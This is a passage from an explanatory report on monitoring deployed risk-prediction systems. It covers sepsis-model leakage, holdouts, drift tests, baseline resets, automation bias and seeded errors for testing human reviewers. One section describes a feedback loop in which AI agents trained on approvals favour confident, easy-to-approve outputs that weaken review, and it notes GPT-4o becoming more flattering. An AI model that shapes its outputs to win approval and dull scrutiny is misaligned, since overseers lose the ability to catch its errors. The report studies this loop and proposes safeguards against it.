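A prediction can also look accurate because staff already suspected the problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and a model that uses the order as an input raises the patient's risk score. The doctor then learns little from the alert, although it counts as a correct prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American tool. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model's accuracy was 62% when they used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis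 detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said they suspect that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because having less information also makes early predictions harder. Epic replied that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. The explanation and Epic's claim could both be true, since a reminder can help a busy ward even if someone there already suspected the same thing.

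The definition of sepsis adds to the difficulty. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. A model that alerted staff five hours before that point would look impressive in a validation study, but these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment two hours before the alert.

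Models that depend on what staff choose to measure are also fragile. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that the pattern of measurements helped to predict deaths in intensive care, but the model that used the pattern did worse than one without it when only a quarter of the observations remained. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined an update that added laboratory results to a model. Admitted patients who had no such results were the most likely to lose their alert, and the share of them that the model caught fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group.

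The claims office could make the same mistake. If investigators add a note to claims they find suspicious, and the score uses that note, the score will seem to detect errors that the investigators had already found. The office should test the score as it stood before anyone worked on the claim.

### Randomising wards or hospitals

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which wards, teams or hospitals receive the predictions, then compare patients' outcomes between the two groups. This shows whether patients do better when staff have the model, which can't be learned from the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this kind of trial the best experiment for showing that a deployment is safe.

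The trial depends on having enough units for chance to balance their differences, and on staff not carrying the predictions from one unit to another. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the trial can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. It also needs many patients, because those in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With $m$ patients per unit and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, it needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many patients as a trial that randomised individuals. For 200 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about five times as many.

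A trial is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps. Once good evidence shows that its warnings save lives, it would be wrong to leave half the wards without them. Hospitals can reduce the problem by introducing the model to every unit in random order, so that units still waiting serve as the comparison. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a Welsh trial that introduced a model for predicting emergency admissions in this way.

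### Holding out some patients

A holdout is a set of cases, often chosen at random, that staff handle without the system's influence. In a hospital, held-out patients can have any treatment, but their doctors don't see a score. The provider retrains the model on these patients alone, because their outcomes reflect ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the hospital must create this group deliberately, since patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute.

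A larger holdout makes the model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size for a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. If the model is updated every five years and the population has 400,000 pregnancies in that time, the best holdout is about 10,271 women, or 2.6%. Their estimates, which rest partly on synthetic data, imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among these women. A second method gives a holdout of 13,313 women with almost the same total number of cases, so the exact size matters little.

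If prediction error falls in proportion to the number of training cases, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population, so smaller organisations have to hold out a larger share of their cases. A region with 4,000 pregnancies, for example, would have to hold out about 1,000 of them, or a quarter.

Chislett and colleagues compare two models to show when a holdout is acceptable. Scotland's SPARRA model estimates a patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year, and family doctors treat the estimate as one consideration among many. Withholding it is unlikely to do immediate or serious harm, so a holdout may be justified. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients who may need immediate life-saving treatment. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout for this model would be a gross violation of research ethics even with consent,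 because such patients cannot give it freely.

Consent is a problem in milder cases too. A random holdout without consent could damage trust, but a model trained only on volunteers may be wrong for other patients, who differ from them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it is often unethical *not* to have a holdout, since every patient then gets a worse score. But their calculation compares total harm, and the held-out patients have not agreed to bear their share of it. A holdout also depends on ordinary care, which may no longer exist if staff have lost the skill of working without the score. If an outcome takes a year to appear, the training data will always be at least a year old.

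### Recording what staff did

Hospitals can also leave the predictions in place and record how staff respond to each one. *From compute to care* describes an early warning system whose clinical pathway required staff to measure vital signs every four hours after an alert. Each week, the team calculated the share of alerts that staff had followed up this way. If the model's accuracy seems to fall, successful treatment is a plausible reason when staff have followed nearly every alert, but not when they have ignored them.

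With a good estimate of how well the treatment works, the hospital can correct the accuracy figures. In the table of 1,000 patients, suppose that the alerts led to 100 extra treatments, each of which lowered the risk by 30 percentage points on average. They prevented 30 deteriorations, and adding these back gives the correct positive predictive value:

$$10\% + \frac{30}{100} = 40\%$$

Ansari and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on a million simulated patients, and its estimates stayed close to the true values. The correction assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that affects both who gets treatment and how patients fare, which nobody can verify. Their version also handles only one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit a sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes. The error is small when the number of treatments can't rise, for instance because the intensive care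 unit is always full.

This mainly requires staff time and better records. Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the necessary systems, and that it may be impossible to tell how far a score influenced a surgeon's decision. Adding the treatment to an ordinary model as another input can backfire, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment raises the risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But in the ECMO example this would leave nothing to learn from in the excluded group, because the prediction influenced every outcome there.

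Recording how staff respond to warnings is the easiest remedy to defend ethically because it doesn't require withholding warnings about any patient. The practice becomes unethical if managers use the records to punish staff for disagreeing with the model.

### Predicting outcomes under a named treatment

Most prognostic models predict what will happen under whatever care patients get. Prediction under intervention estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. For the transplant patient with lung failure, such a model would give one chance of survival with ECMO and another without it. The doctor could then see how much the patient stands to gain from ECMO, which a single figure of 9% doesn't show.

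These models are best trained on randomised trials of the treatment. Training them on ordinary records requires assuming that the records include every important reason for giving the treatment. If doctors had given ECMO mainly to fitter patients and the records didn't include fitness, the model would overstate the benefit. The model also needs data on similar patients who did and didn't receive the treatment, so after five years of excluding transplant patients, the hospital's recent records would be useless for this purpose. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the methods are complex and may be hard to run in real time.

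Using such a model doesn't require withholding anything, but it would be wrong to refuse someone treatment because of an estimate based on hardly any comparable patients. Even a well-built model needs a trial to show that decisions improve when doctors use it.

### Choosing a remedy

An organisation should always record what staff do after each output, because this makes the other remedies much easier to interpret. The choice among those remedies depends mainly on what could happen to someone who goes without the prediction, and then on the delay and the number of cases.

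| Stake | Delay before the outcome | Volume | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet whether the system helps | Short enough for a trial to finish before the system changes | Many cases in many similar units | Introduce it unit by unit in random order |
| Going without the prediction does little harm | Weeks to about a year | Tens of thousands between updates | Small random holdout |
| Going without a proven warning could cause death or serious injury | Minutes to days | Any | Withhold nothing, track missed cases and patients' outcomes |
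| The prediction decides who gets a scarce treatment | Any | Enough trial data on that treatment | Prediction under a named treatment |
| Any | Any | Few cases | Pool records with other organisations, and don't retrain automatically |

If a system fits more than one row, the row with the most serious potential harm should take priority. For example, having plenty of cases would not justify a holdout for sepsis warnings.

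The claims office fits the second row. Suppose its clerks ask for payslips when they see a high score, so many claimants correct their errors and the score looks too pessimistic. The office already draws 200 claims a month at random for checking. These claims can also serve as a holdout if the computer draws them before a clerk sees them and hides their scores from the clerks. The claimants lose very little, because an investigator checks all of these claims anyway. At an error rate of about 5%, the office would find about 120 errors a year in this group. That is enough to tell whether the scores are roughly right on average, but probably not enough to retrain a model with many inputs.

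## Setting baselines and alarms

The random checks give the claims office a new error rate every month, but a rate of 5% means little to a manager who doesn't know the rate before the office had the model. To recognise drift, or gradual movement away from an agreed baseline, the office needs a record of that baseline, part of which it can collect only before launch.

### What to record

| | Before launch | During use |
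|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of claims of each type, usual answers, missing documents | The same figures every month |
| Outputs | Scores from a trial run that staff don't see | Every score, and whether it led to a check |
| Versions | Model, cut-off, form, staff instructions and targets | The date of every change and the reason for it |
| Human actions | How investigators chose claims and how long a check took | What staff did after each score |
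| Outcomes | Errors in a random sample, sums corrected, days until payment | The same, separately for selected and random claims |
| Complaints | Number, subject and result | The same figures every month |

The office should store these records claim by claim, with dates, so that it can work out the figures for any group of claimants. Totals alone would have hidden the neglect of group B in the earlier example. Separate totals for the groups the office had in mind at launch would not be enough either, because the groups that matter can change. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises organisations to watch for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently.

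*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) calls the trial run in the table "silent deployment". The system processes live cases, but staff don't see the results, so it can't affect anyone's care. The claims office could score every claim for a few months while investigators chose claims as before, which would give it outcomes that the scores had not influenced. Yousef and colleagues point out that a silent run can't show how people's decisions will change once they see the output.

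For that, the office needs a second baseline from the first months of real use. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a "pre-monitoring" phase of this kind for some of its methods. While clinicians use the predictions, the monitoring team learns which patients get which treatment, then starts the tests. Anything that goes wrong during this phase becomes part of the second baseline, which is a good reason to keep the first one as well.

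Two entries in the log are easy to forget. If staff choose when to consult a system, the organisation must record when they don't, because they may consult it only about difficult cases, and this habit can change over time. The log should also include the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or alter. A low rate may mean either that the outputs are good or that reviewers are inattentive, and the organisation would have to plant known errors to find out which.

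### Four tests for drift

| Test | What it computes | What it detects | What it misses when the loop moves the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of inputs | How far this month's mix of claims differs from the baseline mix | New kinds of claim, broken data feeds | Whether the office caused the change, for instance by deterring claimants |
| Calibration check | The gap between forecast and recorded errors at each level of the score | Scores that are too high or too low | Forecasts that produce the records that seem to confirm them |
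| Control chart | Whether one month's figure lies outside limits around the baseline | Large, sudden changes | Changes that staff offset, such as by logging trivial slips |
| Cumulative sum | A running total of departures from the baseline | Small changes that persist | The same, because it uses the same figures |

Comparing inputs has one great advantage: it doesn't need outcomes, so the office can do it at once and for all 20,000 claims. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts cases into categories and adds up

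$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is a category's share in the baseline and $p_i$ its share now. If housing claims grow from 40% of all claims to 50%, the index rises from 0 to 0.04. A common rule of thumb takes notice at 0.1, which housing claims would reach at about 56%. But the index can stay at zero while the score gets worse, if the same answers on the form no longer go with the same errors.

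The calibration check does look at errors, but only at recorded ones, so it would have found nothing wrong with the self-fulfilling housing forecast.

A control chart plots a figure over time together with a control limit, and an alarm goes off when the figure crosses the limit. Engineers often set the limit at three standard errors. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls that would not trigger a control chart. For a falling hit rate, the running total in month $t$ is

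$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (b - x_t) - k)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $x_t$ is the month's hit rate, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Usually $k$ is half a standard error and $h$ is five standard errors.

### A slow fall in the hit rate

The office now makes 800 score-selected checks a month. Suppose that 30% of them find an error at launch and that this share falls by half a point every month. The standard error of one month's hit rate is

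$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{800}} = 1.62 \text{ percentage points}$$

Three standard errors are 4.9 points. Leaving out chance variation, the hit rate has fallen by 4.5 points in the ninth month and by 5 in the tenth, so the control chart's alarm goes off in the tenth month. For the CUSUM, the allowance is 0.81 points and the threshold is 8.1:

| Month | Hit rate | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
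|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.0% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 28.5% | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 2.0 | 1.19 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 2.5 | 1.69 | 3.76 |
| 6 | 27.0% | 3.0 | 2.19 | 5.95 |
| 7 | 26.5% | 3.5 | 2.69 | 8.64 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off in the seventh month, and this speed doesn't come with more false alarms. If nothing changed, the control chart would falsely signal a fall about once in 740 months and the CUSUM about once in 940.

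Chance variation narrows the gap between the control chart and the CUSUM in this example, because one unlucky month can set off the control chart early. The chart has a 58% chance of going off by the eighth month. The CUSUM's advantage is much larger when the hit rate drops once by a small amount and stays there. After a drop of 2 points, the control chart would take 26 months on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM would take seven or eight.

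Both calculations assume that the office knows its baseline exactly. If it had estimated the 30% from a single month of 800 checks, the baseline would be as uncertain as the monthly figures the office compares with it. Three standard errors of the difference would then be 6.9 points, so the control chart would not trigger an alarm until the fourteenth month.

The office needs both an overall chart and separate charts for each group, because either kind can detect a decline first. Suppose one group accounts for 200 of the 800 checks, which gives it a three-standard-error limit of 9.7 points. If every group's hit rate falls by half a point a month, this group's chart takes 20 months to go off, compared with 10 for the overall chart. But if the whole decline is in this group, its hit rate falls by 2 points a month and its chart goes off in the fifth month, five months before the overall one.

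### When the baseline moves

Now suppose the office resets its baseline every three months to the current hit rate. The hit rate is never more than 1.5 points below the baseline, so the 4.9-point alarm never goes off. The hit rate falls to 24% after one year and 18% after two, but every quarterly report shows performance within limits. Using the previous quarter's average as the baseline hardly helps, because the gap then peaks at 2 points.

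Resetting the baseline also disables the CUSUM if the running total restarts each time, because the total never exceeds 0.88. If the office keeps the total and resets only the baseline, the alarm goes off, but only after 42 months, when the hit rate has fallen to 9%.

An office can reset its baseline without deciding to. A dashboard that shows the change since last quarter resets it four times a year. A provider that tests each new version of a model only against the previous one resets it with every version, so quality can decline steadily even though each version is nearly as good as the one before.

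An office may have good reason to change a baseline, such as a new benefit rule that makes last year's error rate the wrong comparison. It can add a new baseline and keep the original on the chart, with the date of the change and the reason for it. Someone other than the manager should approve the change, because a manager whose hit rate is falling has a motive to conclude that conditions are different now. Every report should still show the total movement since launch, even if the office thinks most of it is harmless.

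### When the loop moves the figures

A fixed baseline doesn't help if the loop keeps the hit rate steady. Suppose the score gets worse by the same half a point a month, but investigators with a target to meet log just enough trivial slips to keep the hit rate at 30%. None of the tests on the hit rate will go off. By the twelfth month, 24% of checks find a real error and 6% find a slip, so a fifth of all findings are slips. If slips are worth almost nothing, the companion measure, the average sum that a finding corrects, has also dropped by a fifth. At that level, the office decided, the manager must explain the figures to someone outside the team.

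The counter clerks' corrections can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. In the earlier example, they lowered the hit rate from 30% to 24%, which would set off the alarm even though the model was no worse. Random checks are too slow to explain the drop, because the overall error rate falls only from 5% to 4%, and even a full year of checks at each rate could not reliably distinguish the two. The office would learn more, and sooner, from a log of the corrections.

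Feng and colleagues simulated this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, with clinicians closely following its recommendations about whom to call back for an early appointment. They made the model's predictions worse from the 500th patient onwards, in twelve different ways, and compared several versions of the CUSUM, all with limits designed to keep the risk of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients.

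The naive version treated the recorded outcomes as if nobody had acted on the predictions, and its performance was "highly erratic". It was the fastest when predictions got worse for everyone, though this was partly because follow-up appointments had already lowered the measured accuracy as soon as the hospital began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

The best corrected version tested whether the model's predictions were too extreme for any of several patient groups. It was consistently better at detecting deterioration than versions that tracked average accuracy, especially when it was small or affected few people. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since the model may have been badly calibrated from the start. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments avoids the bias, but it sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. These results come from simulations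 of one kind of decision, and the corrected version that needs no randomisation assumes that the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* reports that a related method can control false alarms even while the model and clinicians' use of it are changing. This matters for models that update themselves continually, because many updating methods guarantee good performance only on average over a long period and allow sudden drops. The monitoring method works less well where treatment hides the cases in which the model has got much worse.

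### What practitioners say is missing

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its report NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted participants' remarks and extracts from the papers by theme. They give the total attendance as over 250, although the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They divide monitoring into six categories:

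- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its output is clear and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people.

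The four drift tests belong to the first category, but a feedback loop can span several. In the claims office, a staff target changes how investigators use the score (a human factor), which changes the hit rate (a measure of functionality). If a separate team monitors each category, each team may see only part of the loop.

Rao and colleagues list "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" among the gaps. They use the term broadly, and some of the remarks behind this finding are about using customers' feedback to improve a model. But one participant asked how to monitor drift when monitoring leads more directly to interventions. The claims office has this problem, and Rao and colleagues do not offer an answer. Another participant asked how to document how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system.

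Participants also reported a lack of agreed baselines, thresholds for action, and reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with. One said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The workshops collected opinions and did not count organisations, so they can't show how common these gaps are. Rao and colleagues also focused mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images. A correct answer is often harder to define for such output than for a benefits claim.

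### How many organisations monitor their systems

The best figures come from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey funded by the US health department's technology policy office. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% did not know. About half of the hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for the rest. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also gives 58%, but from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

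These figures are already old. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI by 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Monitoring may not have kept up with this growth.

Sixteen US states surveyed health insurers under their legal powers to examine companies, so the insurers had less freedom to ignore the survey. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 63 of the 93 insurers said they tested for model drift and 25 said they did not. According to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators that published the results, nearly 92% had principles for governing AI, so some insurers have principles but do not test for drift.

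The lowest figure is also the least reliable. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), which the company Pacific AI sponsored, 48% of respondents said their organisations monitored AI systems in production. Gradient Flow recruited its 351 respondents partly through its own newsletter and the sponsor's. Only 30% of the organisations had put generative AI into production, so many of those without monitoring may have had little to monitor.

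A "yes" in these surveys can mean very little. A hospital could truthfully say that it monitors a model if it checks the model's accuracy once a year, or if it resets its baseline every quarter.

### False alarms, privacy and unanswered alarms

An office with ten measures for each of four groups has 40 charts. With limits at two standard errors in either direction, it should expect nearly two false alarms a month, and staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously. With limits at three standard errors, it should expect about one a year. The wider limits delay the detection of real problems, so they suit a claims office better than an intensive care unit, where a few weeks of bad predictions could kill patients.

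Real deterioration seems common enough to justify some false alarms. Yousef and colleagues cite a study by Vela and colleagues that found it in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but caution that this is not the share of deployed tools that will get worse. Yousef and colleagues recommend a warning threshold that triggers an investigation and a stop threshold at which use may be suspended. They treat retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause. An office that retrained automatically after each alarm would start another round of feedback before it understood the previous one.

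Detailed logs also threaten people's privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can help identify someone even when the log contains no name. Monitoring by group needs sensitive information that an organisation may not have, or may have promised not to collect. In the insurers' survey, 32 companies used statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race, and 52 did not. The method they mentioned most often guesses a person's race from their first name, surname and address. Some guesses will be wrong, and random mistakes make the groups look more alike than they are, so a small measured difference is weak evidence of equal treatment. The office could instead ask a random sample of claimants for this information, explain why, and keep the answers from the investigators and the model.

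The same log also records in detail how each investigator works. If managers use it to rank people by speed or by how often they disagree with the score, investigators will adjust what they record, and the office will lose the information it needs to understand the loop. The office should report staff actions by team, limit who can open individual records, and delete those records after a fixed period. Even team figures can identify people if only two investigators handle childcare claims.

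An alarm is useless if nobody has to respond to it. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, so its respondents might be expected to know. Before launch, the claims office should name, for each alarm, a person who must respond by a set deadline and a deputy to cover absences. It should delete any alarm for which it can find neither.

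## Testing whether human reviewers still catch errors

All of the office's alarms rely on what investigators write down, so they can miss an investigator who still records findings but has stopped reading files carefully. Suppose the provider adds an on-screen flag naming a specific error, such as an undeclared job, to about 200 of the claims that the score selects each month. An investigator confirms or rejects each flag. A confirmed flag changes somebody's payment, so the office depends on investigators to notice wrong flags.

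### Why review weakens with use

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Operators still have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge pointed out that the skills needed to take over deteriorate without use. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, quotes a passage on experiments from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

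Gaube and colleagues use "error detection" to mean a person noticing a wrong output, and "handover" to mean a person taking over because the system has failed. The claims office needs both, since investigators must reject wrong flags and be able to find errors unaided when the software is down.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists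 rated 82% and 46% correctly, respectively. Real systems make far fewer mistakes than this simulated one, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

Reviewers can also miss an error because the system missed it. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. They detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. People also defer to other people. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert.

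People tend to trust a system more as they use it, whether or not it deserves that trust. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each smooth interaction adds to their trust, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it fits the claims office, where an investigator who confirms a wrong flag usually hears nothing more about it unless the claimant appeals.

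Caseloads also matter. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as leading open-source AI projects produced more code. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

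### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known field evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a comparison of colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

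Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that, once the software was in use, patients were chosen at random to have a colonoscopy with it. If so, the endoscopists can't have lowered the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without the software by saving it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software was introduced.

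Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. Another reaction published there mentions major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, HMP Global Learning Network reports. An organisation that uses AI to raise caseloads would get weaker review whether its reviewers were tired or had lost skill, but it would need to reduce caseloads in the first case and give reviewers practice in the second.

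A later trial found no lasting drop in detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced ones, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's rate after using the software differed significantly from its rate before.

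The Norwegian data count against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller one remains possible. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, which was for adenomas, was 0.69, below that interval. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and two years of extra experience could have hidden a loss.

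Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish endoscopists worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. The claims office is in the same situation as the Polish endoscopists, because its investigators see claims with and without flags in the same week.

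Software may even help beginners to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six people. The evidence as a whole suggests that people's unaided skills can decline while they are using AI, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how long it lasts.

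### When approvals become training data

Weaker review can also change the system under review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Tired reviewers approve more readily. The developer counts the approvals as successes, so training favours outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. These outputs give the next reviewer less reason to look closely.

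Nobody in this loop has to want careless review. Suppose that 90% of an agent's plans are sound, and that it can present each one briefly and confidently or in detail. Reviewers approve 95% of the brief plans, sound or not. When they see the details, they approve 90% of sound plans and 60% of unsound ones. The detailed style gets an approval rate of

$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 87\%$$

so training on approvals favours the brief style. But reviewers stop 40% of unsound plans when they see the details and only 5% when they don't.

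Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and the evidence for its links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens attention or skill | Some experiments and field studies show this, while the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss |
| Weaker reviewers approve more bad outputs | Experiments show that people accept wrong advice, but the evidence of fatigue among people who supervise AI agents is mostly their own reports |
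| Developers treat approval as success | This is common practice in training and evaluation |
| Training then favours outputs that are easy to approve | Mostly argued, though GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings |
| Those outputs weaken review further | Argued, with some evidence that people mistake fluent writing for accuracy |

Mitchell and colleagues do not cite a study that follows one system through the whole loop. An organisation could look for the loop by tracking whether outputs become shorter or more confident as reviewers show more signs of fatigue. It can also keep approvals out of the training data unless an independent check has confirmed they were right. The claims office could give the provider findings from investigators who had not seen any flags.

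### Two explanations for a falling override rate

The override rate here is the share of flags that investigators reject. It depends on the share of flags that are wrong ($e$), the share of wrong flags that investigators reject ($c$), and the share of correct flags that they reject ($f$).

$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose investigators almost never reject a correct flag, so $f$ is close to zero. In one quarter they see 600 flags and reject 9% of them. In a later quarter they reject 7%, and the provider says its flags have improved.

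| | First quarter | Later, if the flags improved | Later, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 47 | 60 |
| Share of wrong flags that investigators reject | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Flags rejected | 54 | 42 | 42 |
| Override rate | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Wrong flags that get through | 6 | 5 | 18 |

The office can see only the number of flags, the number rejected and the override rate. These three figures are the same in the last two columns, but three times as many wrong flags get through in the last column as in the first quarter.

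### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in the work to test whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method for AI agents and cite research on airport baggage screening, where screeners' performance is measured by projecting images of threats into X-ray scans. Because the office knows how many wrong flags it planted, it can measure $c$ directly.

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags each quarter. Investigators catch 45 of them (90%) in the first quarter and 35 (70%) in the later one. If their ability had not changed, the best estimate of it would be the combined rate of 80%, and the difference between the quarters, measured in standard errors, is

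$$z = \frac{0.90 - 0.70}{\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}\right)}} = \frac{0.20}{0.08} = 2.5$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only 1% or 2% of the time, so review has probably weakened. The office can also estimate the share of flags that are wrong by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. This gives 10% in both the first quarter (9%/0.9) and the later one (7%/0.7), so the flags have not improved.

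Fifty planted flags are enough to detect a large drop in the catch rate but not to measure it precisely. The true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percentage points. If investigators had caught 40 of the 50, the office could not have ruled out chance. To reliably detect a drop from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 planted flags in each period.

If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The office should base the planted errors on wrong flags it has found before and use copies of closed claims, so that no claimant loses money. It should also plant some claims that contain an error but have no flag, because the breast-screening readers did badly on this kind of case. The office must keep planted claims out of the override rate and the provider's training data.

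Investigators should know that the office plants errors, but not which flags are planted or when. Telling them makes the test fairer, but it may make them more careful than usual. Adding 50 planted errors to the 60 real wrong flags each quarter also nearly doubles the number of errors they see. The office may therefore be measuring a level of attention that would fall if it stopped testing.

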